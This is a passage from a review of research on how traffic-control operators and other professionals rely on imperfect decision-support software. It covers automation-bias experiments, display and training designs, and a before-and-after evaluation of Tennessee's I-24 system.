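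Twenty-three undergraduates took part, and Morar analysed the 19 who attempted every condition. Each participant was given 128 trials and no feedback on their performance. Of the 64 trials at the higher reliability, 52 were sound and 12 were faulty. Four of the faulty trials had a wrong recommendation, four had mismatched panels and four had both.

Mean accuracy was 90 per cent with the unreliable computer and 94 per cent with the reliable one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are well above what the computer would have scored alone, so human review helped. The students could work out the right answer from the screen, unlike the people judging lies or matching faces in the studies behind the joint-accuracy formula.

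Requiring students to write reasons raised their median decision time from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds and did not make their decisions more accurate. With the reliable computer, it made their decisions slightly less accurate. Some students said afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate task. Because the computer's reasons appeared only when students had to write their own, the experiment can't show whether seeing the computer's reasons would have helped by itself.

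*Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017) states in its abstract that the order of answers affected performance, but the thesis, a year later, reports no effect of order on accuracy. The earlier statement may refer to a narrower result. With the reliable computer answering first, median accuracy was 100 per cent without the form and 93.75 per cent with it, a difference of one trial in 16.

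### Did the students trust the computer too much?

Morar and Baber also conclude that participants tended to accept the reliable computer's suggestions even when they were wrong. This is the most direct claim of automation bias in road traffic control, but the published figures don't establish it.

The main evidence is how often the students' answers matched the computer's. Median agreement was 25 per cent with the unreliable computer and 81 per cent with the reliable one. A student who made no mistakes would produce the same two figures by accepting every sound recommendation and rejecting every faulty one. A student who copied every recommendation would agree 100 per cent of the time in both conditions.

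Morar acknowledges that faultless students would give this result, but points to those who agreed with the computer more often. At the higher reliability, a quarter of the agreement scores were above about 85 per cent. However, Morar had removed each participant's slowest trials before the analysis, about 11 per cent of trials in this condition. A faultless student would also score 85 per cent if the filter removed three of the 12 faulty trials because the student was slow on them, since the student would then agree with the computer on 52 of the remaining 61 trials.

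With the reliable computer, the students got 6 per cent of answers wrong, or about 3.8 out of 64. Even if every error was on a faulty trial, they missed at most about a third of the 12 faults. If the errors were spread evenly over sound and faulty trials, they missed 6 per cent of the faults.

By the same calculation, the students missed at most 13 per cent of faults with the unreliable computer, and 10 per cent if the errors were spread evenly. They may therefore have missed faults more than twice as often with the reliable computer, as automation bias would predict, or they may have missed them less often. These limits assume that the filter removed the same proportion of sound trials as of faulty ones.

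To settle the matter, a researcher needs to know how accurate participants were on faulty trials alone and how often they rejected sound recommendations. Overall accuracy becomes less informative as software improves, because an operator who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will be 99 per cent accurate while missing every fault. Morar's software recorded whether the computer and the participant were right on each trial, so both figures could be calculated from the original data.

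Students could not copy the computer when they answered first, so if seeing its answer had led them into mistakes, they should have agreed with it more often when it answered first. Morar found no such effect. This is better evidence than the agreement rates, and it counts against over-trust but doesn't rule it out. At the higher reliability, only three of the 16 trials in each block were faulty, so copying the computer on one more of them would raise agreement by just 6 percentage points, which a test on 19 people could miss.

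The students' choice of a final answer is also hard to reconcile with over-trust. They chose the computer's answer over their own more often when it was reliable, but the median student chose their own every time in both conditions. Those who agreed with the computer more often were slightly more likely to choose its answer as the final one. Morar wonders whether they preferred the computer to be accountable. When the two answers are the same, however, the choice between them does not affect the traffic.

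### A faster display

The third experiment compared two displays. The first showed the metering rates and the number of waiting cars in a separate window below the map, and participants had to open the camera picture themselves. The second showed this information on the map beside the ramp and automatically switched the camera picture to the right place.

The 24 participants had no experience of traffic management. They dealt with one alert at a time, using a reference table with four entries. The rate on the nearest slip road had to be low if the main road was congested and high if cars were backing up on the slip road. Each participant did 60 trials, ten for each combination of display and reliability (20, 50 or 80 per cent).

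The integrated display cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds. Participants took 2.6 seconds to gather information instead of 7.1, but then took about a second longer to choose and submit an answer. They also found the integrated display easier to use, giving it a median usability score of 77.5 out of 100, against 50 for the other display. Morar changed the layout and the camera together, so it isn't clear how much time each change saved. In the earlier example of a control room with 65 alerts an hour, saving four seconds on each alert would free up less than five minutes an hour.

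Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays overall. With the integrated display, median accuracy was 95 per cent when the computer was right 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent when it was right 20 per cent of the time. With the separate display, the computer's reliability made no significant difference to accuracy. Morar infers that putting everything in one place may have led participants to trust the computer more and check less, and suggests showing the separate display when reliability is low.

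A difference of one trial in ten is weak support for that conclusion. The thesis tests each display separately and doesn't test whether reliability mattered more on one than on the other. An agency would also have to know that its software had become unreliable before switching displays, and by then it might do better to turn the recommendations off.

Morar takes the agreement rates in this experiment as a sign that people can judge a computer's reliability without being told how well it is performing. He argues that faultless performance by the participants cannot explain these rates, because they did make mistakes. He calculates that at 20 per cent reliability, their mistakes could have lowered agreement to as little as 4 per cent, but it stayed close to 20 per cent.

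Participants who ignored the computer could have produced almost the same agreement rates. Suppose they worked out every answer themselves with the accuracy that Morar measured, and split their mistakes equally between the two wrong actions. At 20 per cent reliability, they would agree with 84 per cent of the computer's correct suggestions and, by coincidence, 8 per cent of its wrong ones. Overall agreement would be 23 per cent, compared with the measured 24 per cent. The table gives the same comparison for all three reliability levels.

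| Computer's reliability | Mean accuracy | Mean agreement | Agreement if participants ignored the computer | Bad suggestions followed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 23% | 13% |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 47% | 13% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% | 74% | 16% |

The last column combines accuracy with agreement. Following a sound suggestion adds one to both counts, so any gap between them comes from the faulty trials. At 80 per cent reliability, 100 trials include 20 bad suggestions. Participants were right in 92 trials and agreed with the computer in about 78, so the faulty trials they answered correctly outnumbered those in which they gave the computer's wrong answer by about 14. Since there were only 20 faulty trials, they gave the computer's wrong answer in at most about three.

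Participants' accuracy rose with the computer's reliability, so they made some use of the suggestions. But there is little sign that they followed bad advice much more often when most of the advice was good. The figures combine both displays, so they could hide a stronger tendency to do this on the integrated one. They also leave out the slowest 14 per cent of trials, which might contain unusually many faulty ones.

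### The American simulator

The Georgia Tech simulator was much closer to a real control room. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors in Advanced Traffic Management Systems (ATMS)* (1996), it displayed computer-generated traffic on Atlanta's roads as if filmed by overhead cameras. In a second phase, developers added driving stations for volunteers, who read the signs, listened to radio reports and decided whether to leave the route. Their decisions fed into the traffic model and changed what the operators saw, so researchers could study operators and driver compliance together.

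In one experiment, operators who had incident-detection software missed fewer incidents and found them sooner. Many agencies set such software to produce few false alarms because they fear operators will stop believing it. Sobhi and Kelly report that operators in the simulator performed best when the software gave more false alarms but missed fewer incidents and detected them earlier. The operators also preferred this setting. A follow-up experiment raised the rates of both hits and false alarms further, and operators did better again with no sign of a heavier workload.

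Operators could tolerate the false alarms because rejecting one took very little effort. The software selected the most suitable camera for each report. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Recommendations for TMC Design*, which covers traffic management centres, operators could then confirm the incident, reject it, mark it as a duplicate or set it aside for later. Without such an arrangement, more false alarms could easily have made performance worse. The experiments were also fairly short, and operators may not remain as tolerant of false alarms over a year of use.

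The researchers also tested ways of controlling the cameras. Operators found incidents faster with preset views of likely trouble spots than by steering the camera. People who used a mouse or keyboard seemed to inspect a site more thoroughly than those with a joystick, who made fewer short movements and zoomed less. A control room could therefore make checks faster and more thorough without changing its detection software.

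Approving messages was harder than checking incidents. *On Whether to Allow Computers to Post Traffic Advisory Messages* (1997) describes an experiment comparing software that posted sign messages itself with software that only suggested them. Appropriate messages reached the right signs sooner and more reliably when the software acted alone. Operators were sometimes slow to respond even when the software's suggestions were prompt and accurate. The paper recommends letting software post messages without someone approving each one, if people have approved the wording in advance and the software's error rate is acceptably low.

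The benefit of reviewing suggestions depends on how many mistakes operators catch. When the suggestions are accurate, waiting for approval can only add delay. Because operators in this simulator rarely caught subtle mistakes, Sobhi and Kelly concluded that having them check messages adds little if the computer's plans are generally adequate. They don't report how many errors there were or what share operators found, so an agency can't use their article to work out how reliable its own software must be before approval stops being worthwhile.

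Operators had particular trouble noticing when the software had posted too many or too few messages for an incident, because they saw each message separately and any one of them could look reasonable. Errors were even harder to detect when the software also controlled radio messages. The evaluators recommended showing the whole response in a single window. The weaker students in Birmingham had a similar problem with ramp numbers, where again no single item on the screen was obviously wrong.

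### Later systems

*Operator Support in Traffic Management* (1996) describes an experiment with an expert system, an early kind of AI that follows rules drawn from human experts. The system combined traffic measurements with qualitative information and operators' rules of thumb. On a set of real traffic scenarios, it identified problems significantly better than numerical analysis alone. The experiment is evidence that operators' knowledge can improve software, but it measured the system's performance, not whether operators would have followed the system when it was wrong.

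Current systems are far more capable than those in these experiments, and they make different kinds of mistakes, such as naming the wrong carriageway in a fluent incident report. There seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which road traffic operators worked with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of language models in traffic management lists operators' reliance among the things researchers should test next.

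They propose having operators do the same tasks with a new tool and with their existing one, then measuring how many errors the operators detect, how long corrections take and how heavy the workload is. They also suggest including ambiguous place names, out-of-date records and questions outside the tool's scope, to see whether it passes them to a person. Those tests would suit a control room better than randomly wrong metering rates, because they involve mistakes such tools are likely to make.

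### Students, simple rules and frequent faults

Nearly all the Birmingham participants were students or other novices. The Grenoble managers did better than most students in the first experiment, so the students' results may overstate how often operators miss mismatched data. But the managers had no experience of adjusting metering rates either, which is partly why Morar left them out of the third experiment.

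The rules may have made over-trust less likely. Participants could find the right answer on the screen within seconds, so they had little reason to depend on the computer. An operator deciding on a diversion can't check the assumed compliance rate that way, so she has more reason to defer to the software on that point and less chance of discovering if it is wrong.

Participants in the third experiment also handled only one alert at a time. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's account, automation bias should be strongest when several tasks compete for attention, a condition the experiment did not test. A student who handles each recommendation well in a quiet computer room may do much worse when also having to answer phones.

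A student's wrong answer had no consequences for anyone. Real consequences might make operators check more carefully, but they might also make them reluctant to overrule the software, if they expect to be blamed for their own bad decisions but not for those it recommended.

These experiments probably differ most from a working control room in how often faults occurred. Even the most reliable computer was wrong about one time in five, so participants often had reason to check it. In a control room that handles four diversion plans a day with software that is right 95 per cent of the time, a bad plan appears about once every five working days, and an operator may have approved 20 good plans since the last one. People who catch faults that occur every minute or so may miss one that occurs once a week, but none of these experiments tested that.

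Researchers plant so many faults because rare ones take a long time to study. If the computer is right 98 per cent of the time, each participant needs 600 trials to see 12 faulty ones. That would take 100 minutes per person at ten seconds a trial, or 20 hours at two minutes a trial, the length of the camera check in the earlier example.

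## Experiments on displays, decision order and training in other control tasks

Researchers have tested more ways to prevent misplaced reliance in cockpits, air traffic control and simulated process plants than in road control rooms. Their participants were pilots, air traffic controllers, students and online volunteers. The results suggest what a traffic agency could try, but they don't show how well it would work on roads.

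### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people tend to perform worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. They used 16 experiments in which people could see the raw information and knew that the aid could be wrong. They scored each of 35 comparisons 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if the difference was not significant, with 2 and −2 for a few more extreme cases. A straight line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at 70 per cent.

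A score of 0 can mean that the aid made no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) therefore repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) using effect sizes, defined here as the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They also dropped studies that lacked a usable comparison and added three others.

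| | Wickens and Dixon | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 | 12 |
| Comparisons | 35 | 34 |
| Break-even reliability | 70% | 65% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63–77% | 39–72% |

The second interval is so wide that an aid at the break-even point could be almost anything from useless to fairly good. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid did harm, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have located a break-even point. In both studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft or drone, and the aid was meant for a secondary task.

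How much an aid helps also depends on the task. An aid that was right 67 per cent of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, with effect sizes of about 3, while one that was right 80 per cent of the time made no significant difference to people operating drones.

The 70 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a correct output. When Rein and colleagues assessed the FAA's software for predicting conflicts between aircraft, its reliability was above their confidence interval if they counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no alert, and below it if they counted none. The detector in the earlier congestion example would be 99 per cent reliable with such cases counted and 8 per cent reliable without them. The researchers found no significant link between performance and precision, the share of alerts that are true, so an agency can't use their analysis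 to work out how high that share must be.

### Air traffic controllers with imperfect aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers software that warned when aircraft would pass too close together, which is called a conflict. Reliable warnings improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, where the warnings were inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better without the software. A single conflict is limited evidence, but it suggests that experience does not prevent omission errors.

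The kind of error also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers did significantly worse with imperfect support than with reliable support, with a weak trend towards worse performance when the software missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms. Rein and colleagues calculated effect sizes from the pair's 2010 paper, which compared certified controllers' performance with and without an aid. An aid that missed a third of conflicts but gave no false alarms barely helped (effect size 0.07), while one that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts helped moderately (0.49). Operators in the Georgia Tech road simulator also did better with more false alarms and fewer misses.

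### Rerouting aircraft around storms

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports the experiment most similar to diverting road traffic. Sixteen people from an FAA research centre, none of them traffic managers, rerouted flights around severe weather. In each four-minute scenario they rerouted five flights, choosing from six open routes for each. A route's score depended on the weather, congestion in their own and the neighbouring airspace, and delay.

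Participants could look up the details of any route, but each look-up took three seconds. Without recommendations, checking every route for every flight would have taken 90 of the 240 seconds in waiting alone. Participants also had to report congested sectors and deal with messages, four of each in the easier scenarios and ten of each in the busier ones.

In most scenarios, software recommended one or three routes. At high reliability, its single recommendation was the best route for four flights and the second best for the fifth. At low reliability, the single recommendation was the second or third best route for every flight.

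Unreliable recommendations lowered scores most when participants were busy. With a lighter workload, they had time to look up other routes and find a better one. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account that people monitor software less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

The differences were modest, with average scores between about 3,950 and 4,300 out of a possible 5,000, partly because the unreliable software never recommended a really bad route. Diverting traffic into a closed street would do far more harm than choosing the third-best of six safe routes. Woroch and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues in which conflict-resolution advice that worked only 80 per cent of the time still led to better performance than no advice.

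### Telling people how reliable the software is

People often make poor use of an aid's stated error rate, even though it is quick to give and should help an operator decide when to check the software. Woroch and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was said to be right. If an aid chooses correctly between two answers 80 per cent of the time, and a person agrees with it in a random 80 per cent of cases, the person will be right 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent if they always agreed.

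Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, divided 36 people looking for financial fraud into four groups. They told one group that the software was 100 per cent reliable, another 90 per cent and a third 80 per cent, and told the fourth nothing about its reliability. Only the 100 per cent group followed the software systematically. Their median accuracy rose to 100 per cent, and they needed half as much time as they had without it. The other three groups, including the one told 90 per cent, were less accurate than the software alone.

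Showing the software's confidence in each answer should be more useful than showing an overall percentage, because it can help operators choose which answers to check. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave participants a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. If both events are equally common, an unbiased aid with that d′ is right about 93 per cent of the time. Participants still gave it far too little weight, and combined its judgement with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

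People may learn more from seeing results. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 online participants played an oil-drilling game with the help of software. After each attempt, they saw how much oil they had found. They followed the software more closely when it was more accurate, and showed no general tendency to trust it too much or too little. Their survey answers about the software varied less with its accuracy than their behavior did. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, also found that participants used feedback on each trial to adjust to the software. Those who had information about how likely its outputs were to be right adjusted only slightly faster.

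Traffic operators get much poorer feedback, since a jam that never forms may mean a false alert or a successful diversion. A control room could partly compensate by showing how accurate the software has been in the kind of situation on the screen. In the earlier example of software that is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only half the time near roadworks, a warning beside plans that involve roadworks would be more useful than the overall figure. No one has tested whether traffic operators would then check those plans more often without also rejecting more good ones.

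### Explaining a recommendation

An explanation can help an operator find an error if it gives her facts to check. For example, she can compare "Two lanes blocked, northbound, parallel street open" with a camera picture or the roadworks list. An explanation such as "High congestion risk based on network conditions" is too vague to check this way, but may still make the recommendation sound more convincing.

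Experiments on explanations and other ways of changing how people use AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies published mostly between 2023 and 2025 and classified the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not clearly either in six. This count has the same weakness as Wickens and Dixon's scores, because it gives a small study with no clear result as much weight as a large one. Even so, the results show that an agency can't assume an explanation will help.

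Explanations also take time to read. If each takes 15 seconds and the control room gets 65 alerts an hour, reading them all would take about 16 minutes an hour. An agency could instead show a one-line reason with each alert and give a fuller explanation only for diversion plans, which are rarer and do more harm when wrong. It should then test whether operators reject more of the bad plans, since asking them whether they like the explanations would not show that.

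### Showing the evidence beside the advice

Software can help an operator understand a situation without recommending a response. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. Another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the aid that recommended a response, even though pilots could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong.

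Manzey and colleagues did not find the same difference when they gave 56 engineering students a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Some students had to find faults unaided. For the others, the software either diagnosed the fault, diagnosed it and listed the repairs, or did both and carried out the repairs once the student approved. Automation bias appeared with all three aids. People may therefore fail to check a diagnosis even when the software doesn't recommend a repair.

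Supporting the operator's own reasoning may also save time. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of AI support with 32 professional pilots. One recommended an option at the end of the decision process, while the other provided information continuously. Pilots decided faster when they had both. Continuous support also helped them think beyond the system's limits, although this help could be disrupted. Some of their comments suggested that designers should focus on helping pilots gather information quickly.

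However, extra information also takes up attention. *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment* describes simulations with 16 certified controllers who used paper flight strips, electronic strips with conflict warnings, or software that predicted conflicts and tested route changes. More automation reduced their situational awareness and increased their workload. It also drew the attention of data controllers, who assist the controller at the radar screen, away from the radar and towards the software. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they judged performance to be better with more automation.

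An agency could show operators the relevant camera picture beside each plan and mark which facts came from live sensors. In the ramp-metering experiment, the integrated display sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate, so convenience alone may not improve checking. The agency would also need to find out whether operators then looked less at the rest of the network.

### Answering first and forced checks

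An operator who makes her own judgement before seeing the software's can't simply copy it, and she has a reason to investigate if the two disagree. But in the Birmingham ramp-metering experiment, the order made no difference to accuracy. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed have people judge first to measure reliance rather than to reduce it.

A control room could ask operators how many lanes are blocked and whether to divert traffic before showing them the recommended plan. This would give the agency the record of unaided choices it needs to calculate reliance. If answering takes 20 seconds, the queue in the earlier example grows by about 43 metres. That delay may be acceptable for a few diversions a day, but answering for 65 alerts an hour would take nearly 22 minutes of that hour. Nobody seems to have tested whether road operators would give a considered answer or enter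 anything to make the plan appear.

A pause can also give people time to check. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others with a similar life-support task. Some participants had to carry out the software's repairs themselves, while for others the software carried them out after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed them. Those with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and coped better when the software failed completely. The comparison is confounded because the two groups were under different time pressure and practice had strong effects. The participants were also free to use the interval, whereas a traffic operator may be on the phone when a plan appears.

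Requiring people to respond to an alarm with a click does not ensure that they check the diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students run the same kind of life-support system. The students had to acknowledge each alarm with a mouse click, then choose and send a repair order. When the software finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent still ordered the wrong repair.

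About four in five of those students had not opened all the information needed to check the diagnosis. The rest had opened everything and followed the diagnosis anyway. Forcing people to display the evidence could therefore have prevented at most about four-fifths of the errors, and probably fewer, because some would have looked at it without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues give three ways people follow wrong advice: they don't look at enough of the evidence, they see that it contradicts the advice but discount it, or they look at it without noticing the contradiction.

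For a diversion, a question that the operator can answer only from the camera, such as which lanes are open, would be a better check than "Are you sure?" The software could then compare her answer with the facts it used for the plan. This would catch a wrong carriageway or lane count, but not a wrong compliance rate. Repeated questions may become routine, as the Birmingham students' written reasons seem to have done, so an agency should reserve them for plans that could do serious harm.

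### One plan or several

Showing several plans should encourage an operator to compare them instead of just accepting one, but it also takes more time and attention. In the experiment by Woroch and colleagues, participants scored higher with one recommended route than with three when the software was reliable. When it was unreliable, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.264). The report's discussion recommends several options for less reliable software on the grounds that three did better than one, but the test does not support that advice.

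The design also favoured a single recommendation. The best of the three recommended routes had the same rank as the route recommended alone, so the two extra routes were always worse. Real software sometimes ranks its plans in the wrong order. If the first plan were best 70 per cent of the time and the second or third were best another 20 per cent, showing all three would include the best plan 90 per cent of the time. This would help the operator only if she could recognise which plan was best.

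Participants rated the software's performance higher when it made one recommendation instead of three. But as workload increased, their ratings of time pressure and effort rose more with one recommendation, so a single answer did not clearly make busy periods easier.

A traffic control room could show one plan by default, let operators open alternatives with a click, and open them automatically in situations where the software often ranks plans wrongly. The alternatives should include "do nothing", because operators may take a list of three diversions to mean that one of them is necessary. An experiment with traffic operators would need to measure how often they choose the best plan, how long they take, and whether the extra plans lead them to reject a good first choice.

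### Grading alerts by likelihood

A graded alert distinguishes probable events from possible ones. In the earlier congestion example, a lenient threshold gave 1,045 alerts a day, of which 8 per cent were true, and a strict threshold gave 163. Software could use both thresholds at once to grade its alerts.

| Grade | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely congestion | 67 | 96 | 41% | 10 |
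| Possible congestion | 19 | 863 | 2% | 55 |

An operator who checked only the likely alerts would have 10 an hour instead of 65. She could look at the others when she had time, and would find some of the 19 onsets that a strict threshold alone would have missed.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether graded alerts help people. Woroch and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which people made better use of alerts that distinguished a possible signal from a likely or urgent one. Colcombe found no such advantage in four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. Participants had to track a target or remember information while watching for conflicts. Alerts set to a lower threshold gave more false alarms and made people worse at the other task, and adding an intermediate grade did not prevent this. Sound made alerts more noticeable but also drew attention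 away from the other task.

The null result may mean that any alert interrupts people, even one labelled unlikely. A traffic control room could therefore use sound only for likely alerts and mark possible ones quietly on the map, where operators would not need to acknowledge them. Before adopting this, it should check that operators still look at the quiet alerts, because ignoring them would have the same effect as raising the alert threshold.

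### Teaching operators where the software fails

An operator who is warned only that software can be wrong still doesn't know when to check it. Half the participants in the FAA rerouting experiment received more specific training, with three extra slides explaining that one version of the software worked well for eastbound flights and another for westbound flights. They also kept a printed card with these rules.

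The extra training made no difference to scores when workload was low, but when workload was high, the trained group scored significantly higher than the untrained group (p = 0.010). The trained participants reported relying more on the software in scenarios where it was reliable, while the others relied on it about equally in all scenarios. The training therefore seems to have helped participants choose when to save time by following the advice.

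Three slides take very little effort to add, but the experiment tested them under favourable conditions. The rules predicted perfectly when the software would be reliable, and the experiment did not test failures that the rules left out. Participants used the rules within the same session of about two and a half hours, so the results can't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks. Each group also had only eight people.

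Interactive training may not add much. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) had eight more novices view the training as slides, without the hands-on exercises. This group did worse in the first practice scenario than those who had done the exercises, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference in the main experiment. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a small difference.

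Working controllers also learn a tool's weaknesses from experience and from each other. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK air traffic operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by a tool were never conflicts, so controllers had to become good at weeding them out. Another considered about 90 per cent of what a tool did "spot on" but had learned to be cautious in certain situations. These are personal estimates rather than measurements of reliability, but they show that experienced users may trust a tool in some situations and not in others, which a single questionnaire score for trust would not show.

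Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, report that controllers compare tools with one another when in doubt and are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. Shared experience can spread a mistaken belief. The researchers did not measure how many errors the controllers caught.

A traffic agency could make a similar card from its own records, listing the detectors that often stick, the junctions missing from the roadworks data and the diversions that tend to overload a parallel street. Operators could add cases at shift handover, and somebody would need to check them against the logs. The agency would also have to update the card whenever the software changed.

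### Letting trainees experience failures

People may take the risk of failure more seriously after experiencing one. Bahner and colleagues warned all the students in their experiment that the software could fail and told them to check it. During an hour of practice, the software missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the software handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, later missed another, and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

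| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed faults in training made far fewer omission errors the first time the software failed to raise an alarm. The difference disappeared at the second missed fault because most of the other students had learned from the first. The students with this training also opened more information while no alarm was on, about 19 items a minute compared with 14. In a control room, this extra checking would take time even when nothing was wrong.

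The training did not help with wrong diagnoses, which it had not included. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look more often for faults when the software was silent. A trainee who has learned to catch one kind of error may therefore still overlook another. A drill on queues that the software misses might not prepare traffic operators for a recommended diversion into a closed street.

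*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the trained group overlooked almost one in five of the faults that the automation missed. These results don't show that training is useless.

Too many failures in training could also make people reject good advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey write in *Misuse of automation* that a failure affects trust and checking more strongly than a period of correct advice does. When the software's support was imperfect, controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study became more confident that they could manage without it. Training should therefore mix failures with many correct outputs, and score trainees on how many good plans they accept as well as how many bad ones they catch.

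A traffic agency could train operators on replays of past incidents that include a stuck detector, an alert for the wrong carriageway, a missed queue and an unsuitable diversion. It should save some kinds of error for the final test, to see whether trainees catch mistakes they have not met in training. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after training, so an agency would have to repeat the test months later to decide how often operators need a refresher.

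### Practising without the software

Operators who only supervise software may lose the skills they need to replace it. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had worked with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. This trouble appeared within an experiment, so it may be worse in a control room that has used recommendations for years, although operators who once worked manually may also retain skills the students never had.

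UK air traffic controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their authorisation, according to Procter and Rouncefield. This keeps them in practice, but the rule does not require them to work without decision support. The researchers suggest that rotating roles and continuing hands-on control could protect skills if AI takes over more of the work, but they have not tested how many hours would be enough.

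A road operator could practise on recorded incidents by finding the queue, choosing signs and planning a diversion with the recommendations turned off. This takes staff time but does not affect drivers. Turning the recommendations off on live roads would make traffic worse if the software is good, and a quiet night would give little practice in handling a serious crash. An agency could compare operators who do these drills with those who don't by timing both groups during a planned software outage. It should also test both groups on wrong recommendations, because an operator who can plan a diversion may still not check one that the software recommends.

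### Planting faults during live work

Errors in a working control room may be too rare to keep operators alert. An agency could occasionally insert a false alert or an unsuitable plan into normal work, then tell the operator at once whether she caught it. Bahner and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this approach. Students who had only been warned about failures overlooked the second fault that the aid missed much less often than the first, after experiencing just one failure during the test. However, the researchers did not design the experiment to test planted faults, and the students had also gained practice by then.

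Suppose a control room handles 20 plans a week, one of them bad. Adding one planted bad plan a week would raise the share of bad plans from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Operators might then check more carefully, but they might also reject more good plans. Over a year, the agency would have about 50 planted plans, enough to tell whether the operators as a group catch most of them but far too few to rank individual operators.

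Planted faults are riskier than drills. If an operator approved a faulty test plan, the software would have to stop it before it reached the signs. It would also have to withdraw the test if a real incident began. A planted fault should look like an error the software could really make, or operators will learn only to recognise tests. Missed queues are harder to plant than bad plans because hiding a real queue would delay the response, so they are better tested with recorded incidents in a training room.

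## Before-and-after evaluations of systems in use

An experiment lasts a few hours or days, so it can't show how a decision support system affects a real road over months of use. An agency can look for such effects by comparing traffic before and after it switched the system on. The evaluator still has to estimate what would have happened without the system, because weather, roadworks and new road signs also change traffic.

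### What Tennessee switched on, and when

Tennessee's Department of Transportation has used an AI decision support system on Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro since September 2023. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) evaluates the system together with the new road equipment it controls. This is mainly 67 overhead gantries, about one every half mile in each direction, with signs that show variable speed limits and mark lanes as open or closed.

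The software lowers the posted speed limits when radar detectors show slow traffic ahead. For the lane signs, it relies on control-room operators to enter which lanes are closed. It can also recommend a diversion and email the cities along the route to confirm new signal timings. Castro and Barbour did not evaluate the diversion advice, because work on the parallel streets finished more than a year late. The software also could not yet select signed detours or compare the expected results of different response plans. Their results therefore mostly concern speed limits and provide almost no evidence about rerouting.

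The signs went live on 20 June 2023. On 17 September, the software began to advise technicians based on rules the project team had written. On 8 March 2024, a version that also used AI to make suggestions replaced it. The table compares each stage with the average for the same dates in earlier years. Primary crashes are those that did not result from an earlier crash.

| Stage | Primary crashes | Eastbound clearance time, minutes | Incidents logged |
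|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, no software advice | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 363 to 289 (−20%) | 2,162 to 2,309 (+7%) |
| Advice from fixed rules | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 365 to 284 (−22%) | 3,669 to 3,316 (−10%) |
| Advice from rules and AI | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 361 to 268 (−26%) | 6,821 to 6,554 (−4%) |

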